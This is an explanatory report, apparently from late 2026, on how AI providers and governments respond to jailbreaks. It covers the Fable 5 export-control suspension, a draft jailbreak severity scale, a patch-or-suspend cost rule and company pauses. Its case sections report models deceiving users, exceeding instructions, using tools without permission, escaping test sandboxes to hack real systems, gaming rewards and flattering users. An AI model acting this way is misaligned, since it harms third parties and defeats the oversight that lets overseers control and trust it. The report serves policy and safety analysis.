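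Anthropic and the government disagree about how much they discussed. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said that talks had gone on for hours early on June 12. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. about a national security threat and gave no further details. In its statement that evening, Anthropic said the government had provided only "verbal evidence". The two sides apparently did no joint technical assessment before the Commerce Department issued its order.

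In these public accounts, officials don't identify anything Fable 5 produced that a weaker model could not, though they may have had evidence they couldn't publish. Later testing gives Anthropic some support. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards from before and after the episode and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That view concerns the safeguards as a whole, so it doesn't settle how serious this particular technique was.

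CyberScoop reports that dozens of security experts also signed an open letter against the restrictions. The letter shows how much defenders value such models, but it is weak evidence about what the researchers found, because Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report.

Based on the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right that the output was minor, but it is less certain whether the technique could have led to something worse.

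### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The dispute was hard to resolve partly because there was no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. Herrera and Nolan, citing Politico, report that by June 18 Anthropic and the government were discussing a joint framework for judging which jailbreaks pose a serious danger. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it had worked on with its Glasswing partners. The scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores software flaws from 0 to 10.

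The draft has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** measures how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 requires output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if many of the answers are wrong, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the good ones.
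- **Breadth of capability gain** measures how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** measures how much effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** measures how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential gets 0.

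If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however famous or easy to use it is. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores, and the total sets a provisional level. The assessor can use judgement to raise that level but not to lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it when a single output is grave enough, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. Other reasons to raise it are that the jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes more dangerous when combined with others.

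*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a common database attack, like those found in tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

A useful example from Anthropic is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been rated highly because the capability gain was large. A jailbreak that leads a model to the same flaw today is rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw and the capability gain is therefore zero.

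Anthropic published the scale after it had restored Fable 5, so nobody could use it during the June dispute. Applying it to the Amazon report shows that the two sides disagreed about capability gain. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the gain is zero and the report is CJS-0. An official who believed that the bypass gave attackers something new would then score the other axes. Breadth would presumably be above zero, because the technique worked on several vulnerabilities. The manual steps would lower the score for ease of weaponization. Discoverability would have started near zero while Amazon kept the report confidential, then risen once the press described the technique, so public argument about a jailbreak can make it more serious.

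### How the scale could give the wrong answer

Adding the scores could hide one extreme value. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4. One jailbreak gives experts powerful help against a single target, but it takes great skill to use, and only one trusted researcher knows it. It scores 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4. Another gives slight help with a few tasks, takes moderate effort and is fairly hard to find. It scores 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. Yet few people would call the two equally serious if the first one's target is the software that runs a country's hospitals.

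There is still a reasonable argument for adding the points, because if each point stands for the same multiple of risk, adding points is the same as multiplying risks. With a factor of three per point, both jailbreaks come out at 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times the starting risk. Multiplication also explains the rule about zero gain, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does so however many people know it. But the argument holds only if a point means about the same on every axis. Making a secret technique public could multiply its users by thousands, while a slightly broader technique might only double the damage. Anthropic's power to raise a rating is a sensible remedy for extreme cases, but it depends on someone choosing to use it.

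When a provider rates jailbreaks of its own model, the rater works for the company with the most to lose from a high rating. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to boast about models that withstand outside testing, which gives them a reason to understate severity. The ban on lowering a rating doesn't prevent this, since a provider can give a low score for capability gain at the start. It can also choose which other models to compare. For example, Anthropic's own test would put the Amazon report at the bottom of Anthropic's scale.

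Publishing the criteria helps, because an expert with access to a report can redo the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and let an independent expert hear appeals. A provider that overruled the expert would need its leaders' approval and have to include the case in published statistics. Resilient Cyber would rather put an independent body in charge of the scale, preferably OWASP, a security organisation that is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The writer helped found that project, so this preference also reflects a personal interest.

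The moving baseline is harder to fix. A rating should fall when a jailbreak no longer adds anything, as with Log4Shell. But if the baseline includes what rival models do once jailbroken, the worst-protected model lowers the ratings for every other model. An attacker who can break one model for under $300 gains little from breaking a better-protected one for the same task. Each provider could then truthfully say that a jailbreak of its model adds little, even though attackers have plenty of help available.

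A severity score also leaves out where people use the model. Resilient Cyber compares a chatbot that answers customers' questions with an agent that controls a company's live systems, where the same jailbreak is far more dangerous. Software security has the same problem with CVSS scores, which don't reflect whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed. The American cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on them. A provider can't see everything its customers have connected to a model, so customers would have to make part of the assessment themselves, though Resilient Cyber expects that most won't.

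### The CNAS proposal and other scales

CNAS had proposed its own four axes on June 26, a few days before Anthropic published its draft. They overlap but aren't identical:

| What the assessor wants to know | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How widely the technique works | Breadth, across cyberattack tasks | Universality, across unrelated subjects as well |
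| How much work an attack takes | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| Who could obtain the technique | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Whether it works beyond a single exchange | No separate axis | Depth |

Depth is a valuable addition because a jailbreak that works for one question may give an attacker advice, but one that works throughout a long task could let the model carry out much of the attack. Anthropic's scale might partly capture this under ease of weaponization, where the score rises as the model does more of the work. But CNAS offers no scores or formula, so two officials could agree on all four descriptions and still disagree about the overall danger.

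The bigger difference is that CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to do the rating. They would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test it on models from across the industry. Testing variants would help determine whether the Amazon technique worked on harder tasks, which Anthropic's published comparison left open. Testing several companies' models would show whether the weakness was limited to one of them.

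Having the government assess a jailbreak avoids the provider's conflict of interest, but the government may have its own. The administration had already fought Anthropic over a Pentagon contract when it heard about the jailbreak, and Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected. A published technical assessment would make such a denial easier to check.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 and sets minimum results for submitting them to its bounty programme. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) lists scope and ease of deployment among the forum system's other criteria, which makes the system close to Anthropic's draft. The forum's members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so its system has a better chance of becoming a common standard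 than one company's draft. Without a common standard, the same jailbreak could be rated critical on one scale and moderate on another.

### Telling governments and other providers

On June 30, Anthropic promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and notify the appropriate parts of the US government. It also promised to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them. It is setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, it says it will start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity.

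Other providers need to know too, because a technique that works on one model may work on several. The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an agreement that lets its members share such information. The members don't publish how much they use it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to. Researchers could warn the other companies themselves, but it is legally unclear whether the bounty programmes' non-disclosure agreements allow it. The first company to receive a report may therefore be the only one that learns of the most dangerous jailbreaks, which work across many models.

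CERT/CC, a coordination centre set up at the Software Engineering Institute in 1988, takes reports of software flaws, contacts every affected company and arranges when to publish. This prevents any single company from suppressing a finding indefinitely. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the same process, though companies can still choose not to take part.

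Anthropic's promise to tell the government about jailbreaks covers only significant ones, and Anthropic decides which ones are significant. It rated Amazon's finding as minor, so under the promise as written, it might not have had to report the jailbreak that led to the suspension.

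## Choosing between a patch, restricted access and withdrawal

A provider that has confirmed a problem must decide how much of its service to withdraw. Switching the model off is the most drastic option, and many problems don't require it. CNAS recommends matching the response to the danger, from patching a jailbreak, through broader changes to the safeguards and identity checks, to cutting off public access. It also suggests strengthening the systems that attackers are likely to target, which helps even if the attackers switch to another company's model.

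### The measures from lightest to heaviest

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien and colleagues listed 20 ways to restrict a released model, ranging from blocking one user to destroying the model. The main options differ in how quickly they work, how easily the provider can undo them, who bears the cost and how they fail:

| Measure | Speed | Reversibility | Who bears the cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
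| Patch for one problem | Hours to days, longer with retraining | Easy | Mostly the provider | Attackers reword the request |
| Stricter classifier | Hours to days | Easy | Users with harmless requests | New techniques get past it |
| Fallback model | Hours, if the older model is still running | Easy | Users who get weaker answers | The older model may do the same harm |
| Usage limits | Minutes to hours | Easy | Heavy users | One answer may be enough to do harm |
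| Identity gate | Days to weeks, unless vetting already exists | Slow, if the provider readmits people one by one | Honest users who can't pass, and the provider | Attackers steal or borrow an account |
| Removal of a feature | Hours | Easy, until customers rebuild without it | Customers whose products need it | Attackers find another route |
| Rollback | About a day for GPT-4o | Easy while both versions exist | Users who prefer the new version | The old version may share the fault |
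| Suspension | Minutes to hours | Technically easy, but customers may not return | Every user, and the provider | Attackers move to other models |

The speeds are rough estimates because they depend on what the provider has already built. The order is also approximate, since a limit of one request a day would hurt most customers more than losing a minor feature.

A patch often means new standing instructions or extra training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a common kind of safety training steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing the underlying ability, so someone who finds a new way to ask may still get the answer.

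Usage limits work best against harm that depends on volume. A cap on hourly requests would slow a disinformation campaign, but it wouldn't stop someone who needs a single answer about a dangerous virus.

An identity gate also depends on the security of everyone it lets in. Unauthorised users reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through an Anthropic supplier's systems, according to VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*. Anthropic said it was investigating and had seen no evidence of a problem beyond that supplier.

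Removing a feature can break a product completely, even though it sounds mild. If a provider reduces the amount of text a model can process at once, an application that sends it long contracts may stop working.

Providers can combine these measures. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that finds people using its model to run a campaign against a small country's government. It limits hourly requests for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services. In another hypothetical case, attackers are getting past a company's filters faster than it can fix them. The company considers keeping its approved customers connected, but decides against it because the attackers might hijack their accounts. Exempting trusted users therefore makes sense only if the provider can protect their accounts.

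Some newer safeguards act on a single task. OpenAI runs a monitor alongside GPT-6 Astra that stops an agent when it appears to be doing something unauthorised. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the action and continue, but for a business using the API, the task stops. Even with some false alarms, this disrupts customers much less than suspending the model.

### Preparing to act quickly

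O'Brien and colleagues adapted their procedure from cybersecurity, where companies already had teams to deal with break-ins. It has four stages:

1. **Preparation.** The company works out what could go wrong, what would trigger a restriction and who may order one. It also arranges fallbacks for customers.
2. **Monitoring and analysis.** Staff and automated tools watch how the model behaves and how people use it, and pass on worrying cases.
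3. **Execution.** The company contains the damage, repairs the cause and tells customers and the authorities.
4. **Recovery and follow-up.** The company tests the repair, decides whether to restore the model and finds out why it missed the problem.

Containing a problem and fixing it often require different measures. A provider can disable an account in minutes, but retraining a model to refuse a type of request takes much longer and can introduce new faults. The provider may therefore start with a broad restriction and replace it with a narrower one later.

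One hypothetical scenario shows why a company should decide beforehand when to restrict or withdraw a model, and who can do it. At about one in the morning, a model begins hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power for a task. When the share of unsatisfactory answers passes 3%, an automatic rule cuts off everyone except essential users. By five o'clock the security staff have worked out that something has hacked the system. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the security team shuts the model down, as the company's plan allows.

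By August 2026, OpenAI had a rule for pausing its own research over security concerns. If its monitoring finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule covers internal work, where a false alarm delays researchers. If it were applied to a public model, a false alarm could interrupt thousands of businesses.

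That expense is one reason companies hesitate, and the framework describes others beyond lost sales and angry customers. A service contract may promise that a model will be available for a minimum share of the time, which pressures the provider to restore it too soon. A company may also doubt that withdrawal will do much good if open-weight models are about to catch up. Staff who have dealt with many false alarms may dismiss a real warning.

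O'Brien and colleagues suggest writing the right to restrict a model into customer contracts, offering refunds or credits, and perhaps pooling losses between companies, as shipowners do through mutual insurance. Contracts and refunds would make a provider more willing to act, but they wouldn't keep a hospital's software running, so O'Brien and colleagues also want customers in critical fields to keep a backup, though they acknowledge that some won't do so properly.

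A good emergency plan could also make a company less careful before release. O'Brien and colleagues worry that competition may lead developers to play down risks in testing and rely on corrections afterwards. They consider careful testing the better protection because some harm cannot be undone. For example, blocking a user who has already published the design of a pathogen does not remove the design from circulation.

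### A simple rule for suspension

A provider can make its reasoning clearer by putting rough numbers on the choice. Suspension prevents only the harm that attackers couldn't do with other tools, so an illustrative rule is to suspend a model if

H × (1 − s) > C

H is the daily harm that people do with the model, s is the share of that harm they could do with other tools, and C is the daily cost of suspension to the provider and its customers.

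Suppose attackers use a model to do $2 million of harm a day, they could do 80% of that harm with other tools, and suspending the model would cost $3 million a day. Suspension would prevent only $400,000 of harm a day, so the provider should patch the model while it keeps running. Suspension would be worthwhile only if the total harm exceeded $15 million a day, which is the $3 million cost divided by the 20% of harm that depends on this model.

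The result depends heavily on how much harm attackers could do with other tools:

| Share of harm possible with other tools | Daily harm needed to justify suspension |
|---|---|
| 0% | $3 million |
| 50% | $6 million |
| 80% | $15 million |
| 95% | $60 million |

Two careful people can therefore agree on the harm and still disagree about suspension, because they differ on how much of that harm other tools could do. If the harm is $20 million a day and other tools could do 80% of it, suspension prevents $4 million a day, which is more than it costs. If other tools could do 90%, suspension prevents $2 million a day, which is less than it costs. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how much other tools could do in the case of Fable 5, although neither published an estimate in dollars.

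The rule compares suspending the model with leaving it as it is, but a provider usually has options in between. In the first example, with $400,000 of preventable harm a day, a stricter classifier might stop 70% of that harm and cost users $100,000 a day in blocked work. The remaining harm and the cost of the classifier would then total $220,000 a day, less than the cost of either doing nothing ($400,000) or suspending the model ($3 million). The classifier would also raise the break-even point for suspension from $15 million of total daily harm to about $48 million, because suspension would prevent only the harm that gets past the classifier.

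### What the rule leaves out

Rare catastrophes can outweigh the everyday harm. If the jailbreak also creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of an attack causing $50 billion in damage, and no other tool could be used for that attack, it adds $5 million a day in expected harm, enough to justify suspension. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it adds only $500,000 a day, and the model should stay on. Nobody can measure such small probabilities for a new technique, but the arithmetic is still useful because it shows that the decision depends on the guess about how likely the attack is.

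Uncertainty can also justify a brief suspension while the provider investigates. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a jailbreak would cause $1 billion of damage over the next two days, which is how long the investigation will take. A two-day suspension costs $6 million and avoids an expected loss of $10 million. The case for suspension weakens quickly if the investigation takes longer than planned, or if a temporary filter could prevent most of the damage.

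The daily harm from a jailbreak or an outage also changes over time. A jailbreak does more harm as people share it. An outage may be worst in its first hours, before customers switch to a backup, or it may get worse over several weeks as they miss deadlines and leave. A provider that decides to keep a model running should therefore estimate both harms again the next day.

The choice depends partly on whose losses the provider counts. A provider sees its own lost revenue immediately, while the victims of an attack may be strangers who never learn which model the attacker used. A provider that counts only its own losses will tend to suspend models too rarely. However, it may also give too little weight to customers who depend on the model, including defenders who use it to find and repair flaws. Some of these customers' losses are hard to put in dollars, since people could die if a hospital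 or an emergency service lost a model.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI traced the flattery in its April 2025 GPT-4o update partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new signal helped weaken an existing one that had limited flattery.

A few expert testers warned OpenAI that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

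After watching the results for two days, OpenAI gave the model new instructions, a lighter measure than the rollback that followed. It spread the rollback over about a day to keep the service stable and avoid creating new problems.

This model version was unusually easy to withdraw. OpenAI still had the old version, users had been happy enough with it a few days earlier, and hardly anyone had had time to build a product around the new one. If OpenAI had discovered the problem a year later, many customers might have adapted their software to the update and found switching back disruptive.

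The finding explains this rollback better than any special caution by OpenAI does. The update went out because the company tolerated uncertain warnings. OpenAI changed its stated policy after the episode, promising to let problems with deception, reliability or personality block a launch even when it can't measure them well and users like the model. It also admitted that it had not announced the update properly because it expected the effect to be subtle.

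### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had a chance to keep that promise 17 months later, with GPT-6.1 Astra. On September 28, 2026, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said OpenAI was holding the model back because it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press).

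Jain gave more detail in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But besides being dishonest and not asking permission, it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. These problems are related to what made the model attractive, because an agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle may also ignore obstacles it should respect.

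The predecessor had also set a high standard. OpenAI had tested GPT-6 Astra on very hard hacking exercises in which the model could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6.1 could therefore be worse than GPT-6 and still behave better than some older models, but Jain's remarks don't establish whether it did.

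Beaumont reported that OpenAI had delayed the model, while Zeff wrote that the company was scrapping the release and would concentrate on making future models safer. Either way, customers didn't get an upgrade in October.

There is good evidence that OpenAI's own stance contributed to the decision. It had said in advance that deception could block a launch, and it then gave up a more capable product without any known order to do so. But the company was also under pressure. A week before the GPT-6.1 announcement, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. The announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington.

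Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra also disrupted customers less than suspending it after release would have. They could keep using GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released only that month, and two more GPT-6 models released the previous week (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI might not have withdrawn GPT-6.1 for the same faults if they had been discovered six months after release, when businesses already depended on it.

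### Restrictions after the summer break-ins

The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, led the company to restrict its own research use of models. The models involved in the break-in had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI says it immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume.

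OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results, for two weeks on models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28. The pause had little effect on customers, and Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products continued. Fortune also reported that outside experts estimated the computing cost of investigating the hack at $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI said the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the hack.

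*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that Anthropic began on July 23, covering 141,006 of its own test runs. The company stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, after finding signs that models had reached the internet. It identified three incidents in which models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets and had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside contractor's test environment had left the connection open.

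In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public site. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login details stolen from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the company restricted. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, its own tests more briefly, and the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Before outside testing resumed, it asked its partners to isolate the tests from the internet by default, tell the model exactly what it may attack, and watch each run so they can stop it. These rules did not apply to customers using Fable 5 or other models with the normal safeguards.

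Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model misbehaviour. It later found a fourth incident and took a more serious view, concluding that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When Anthropic simulated part of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

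Those figures are troubling, but they don't necessarily justify withdrawing public models. The models in the incidents ran without their cybersecurity filters because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it had first reported. Public users would also rarely ask a model to spend many hours trying to break into something.

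This reasoning is less reassuring for Mythos 5, which Anthropic's trusted partners use without cybersecurity safeguards. Some of their work resembles the tests. At the end of August, the partners still had access, and Anthropic was still writing safety practices for them. Keeping the model available helped defenders, but its safety depended more on the partners' own precautions.

### Did the two companies' postures differ?

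OpenAI and Anthropic made different public statements but took similar action. In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At the time, OpenAI was presenting its slowdown as evidence that it would act when abilities outpaced safety. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed its own pauses, becoming the second leading company to admit stopping some advanced training over hacks by rogue agents, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Both companies restricted tests and training while continuing to serve customers, a shared response that their similar findings explain better than their different statements do.

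Political pressure may have contributed. TechSpot wondered how far a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced OpenAI. His post was dated August 10, well after OpenAI's first emergency stop, so it cannot explain that step. It might have affected later ones, since OpenAI did not say exactly when the broader slowdown began. In July, members of Congress had also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to Representative Ted Lieu's office.

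Anthropic's earlier actions are better evidence of its approach because they came before the break-ins became known. In February, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. These steps suggest that Anthropic is willing to slow down when it finds a problem. But they had little effect on customers, so they are a poor guide to whether it would withdraw a popular product.

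### The GPT-5.5 jailbreak and Fable 5

The universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 is a better test because the model was meant for public use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 23, 2026) describes the model's safeguards as the company's strongest yet. That month, the UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied for testing. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that it also worked when the model acted as an agent over several exchanges.

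OpenAI responded by updating its safeguards several times, according to The Decoder, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. There is no sign that OpenAI withdrew the model. It added a faster model to the range on May 5 (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026), and Anthropic was able to use GPT-5.5 in June for its comparison with Fable 5.

| | GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 |
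|---|---|---|
| Who found the jailbreak | The UK's AI Security Institute | Researchers at Amazon |
| Reach | Every malicious cybersecurity request in the test | A few tasks, and minor according to Anthropic |
| What the provider wanted | To strengthen the safeguards and keep selling | To keep selling |
| Known government order | None | US export-control order |
| Outcome | Apparently stayed on sale | Suspended from June 12 to July 1 |

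The model with the broader reported jailbreak stayed on sale, while the other went offline. The government order is the most convincing explanation, because both companies were prepared to sell a model with known weaknesses while improving its defences. Anthropic showed this when it released Fable 5 knowing that the UK institute could jailbreak it.

The comparison is imperfect because the models had different abilities. Officials may have considered any gap in Fable 5's safeguards more dangerous because of the Mythos 5 model underneath. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos in the institute's attack tests, which weakens that argument. But those tests used the earlier Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5 may have been more capable.

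The companies' reactions may have mattered too. OpenAI began updating its safeguards after the institute's finding. CNAS writes that the Commerce Department issued its order when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. However, a source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to deal with the problem.

Secrecy also affects the choice between a patch and a suspension. A universal jailbreak could do enormous harm if criminals had it, which would be a strong reason to suspend the model under the cost rule. But while only the provider and a government institute know the method, the daily harm may be close to zero. The provider then has time to repair the model while it keeps running, unless someone else finds the method first.

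## Complying with a government order to suspend a model

A government can decide for a provider whether to patch a model or suspend it. The US Commerce Department did this on June 12, 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic launched both models on Tuesday, June 9. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the date several times and that the government did not object. In a Reuters story carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic said that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

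Accounts differ on whether officials had asked for the Amazon finding that Andy Jassy gave them on Thursday, June 11. Herrera and Nolan describe an unprompted remark, but Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was answering a request for feedback. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests at the White House's request. Axios reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

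Much of what is known about Friday, June 12, comes from people who spoke anonymously:

| Time (Eastern) | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others discuss the model | Unnamed officials, in Cai and Haslett |
| About noon | The government asks to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | A person close to Anthropic, in Cai and Haslett |
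| 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An Anthropic source, in Axios |
| By about 1:15 p.m. | Amodei is on the phone with senior officials, and has three calls in all | Unnamed people on both sides, in Cai and Haslett |
| 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | Anthropic's public statement |
| 9:59 p.m. | Fable 5 stops answering | A log that one user published |

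The log comes from Willison (2026), whose script had been sending Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The last failed attempt returned an error message recommending Claude Opus 4.8.

Officials told Politico that they could not reach Amodei at first because he was at a wellness retreat. An Anthropic spokesperson called this "absolutely false". The person close to the company said Anthropic had offered other senior leaders to talk to in the meantime. That might partly explain why officials describe hours of talks on Friday morning, while Anthropic describes a sudden call at 1 p.m.

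If the 90-minute period began at 1 p.m., the deadline passed almost three hours before the letter arrived. During that time, Anthropic kept the models running while officials were asking it to withdraw them. It took them offline less than five hours after receiving the letter.

### Why a ban on foreign nationals stopped everyone

The order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those who work for Anthropic. Export rules don't count US citizens or lawful permanent residents as foreign, so a French engineer with a green card could still use Fable 5, but one on a temporary work visa could not.

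To comply with the order, Anthropic would have needed reliable nationality checks on its own users and on its customers' users. Blocking internet addresses outside the United States would have left foreign nationals inside the country connected and cut off Americans travelling abroad. Business accounts made compliance harder, because a company may connect Fable 5 to a product through a single account and serve thousands of people whom Anthropic never sees. After the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality checks.

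Anthropic also had no time to build them, because the order took effect immediately. The company could apply for a licence through the Commerce Department's online portal, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. But the department required an "individually-validated" licence, which suits a shipment of machinery better than a service offered to hundreds of millions of people. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, threatened criminal and civil penalties for any breach.

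The ban on foreign staff could also have slowed the repair. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Rozenshtein (2026) points out that the ban might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

### How the order ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. They met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, and Cairncross joined them. Lutnick held regular calls with the company, according to a Reuters source. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks ended on Tuesday without a deal. Two days later, an Anthropic executive told reporters in Seoul that the company was "very confident" the models would return within days.

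Lutnick first eased the controls on June 26, when he allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 without a licence. In a letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic restored access the next day, with a new classifier aimed at the Amazon technique.

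### The letter and the law behind it

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control civilian products and technology that could also serve military purposes. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system under rules called the Export Administration Regulations. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for something that previously needed none. The letter is private and takes effect without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule.

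BIS has used these letters fairly often to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. That analysis calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because the order covered every foreign national in the world.

The Commerce Department did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the best legal analysis of the text, identifies two provisions that the department cited. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence for an item when there is an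 unacceptable risk that a foreign military-intelligence service will use it.

News reports about the letter seem to conflict. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), News Times' reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. According to Reuters, he acted because officials feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Both reports can be right if Lutnick named the kind of danger the regulation covers but gave no facts to support it. The Harvard Law Review essay similarly notes that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

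The regulation is also an odd choice because it concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while the order applied equally to Canadian civilians. The government might answer that a hostile intelligence service can easily recruit or impersonate a Canadian, but that argument would justify almost any worldwide ban and make the regulation's list of countries rather pointless.

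### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export controls also apply to some transfers that never cross a border. If a company in California gives controlled technology to an Iranian engineer in its office, the law can treat this as an export to Iran. Lawyers call this a "deemed export", which is how the order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States.

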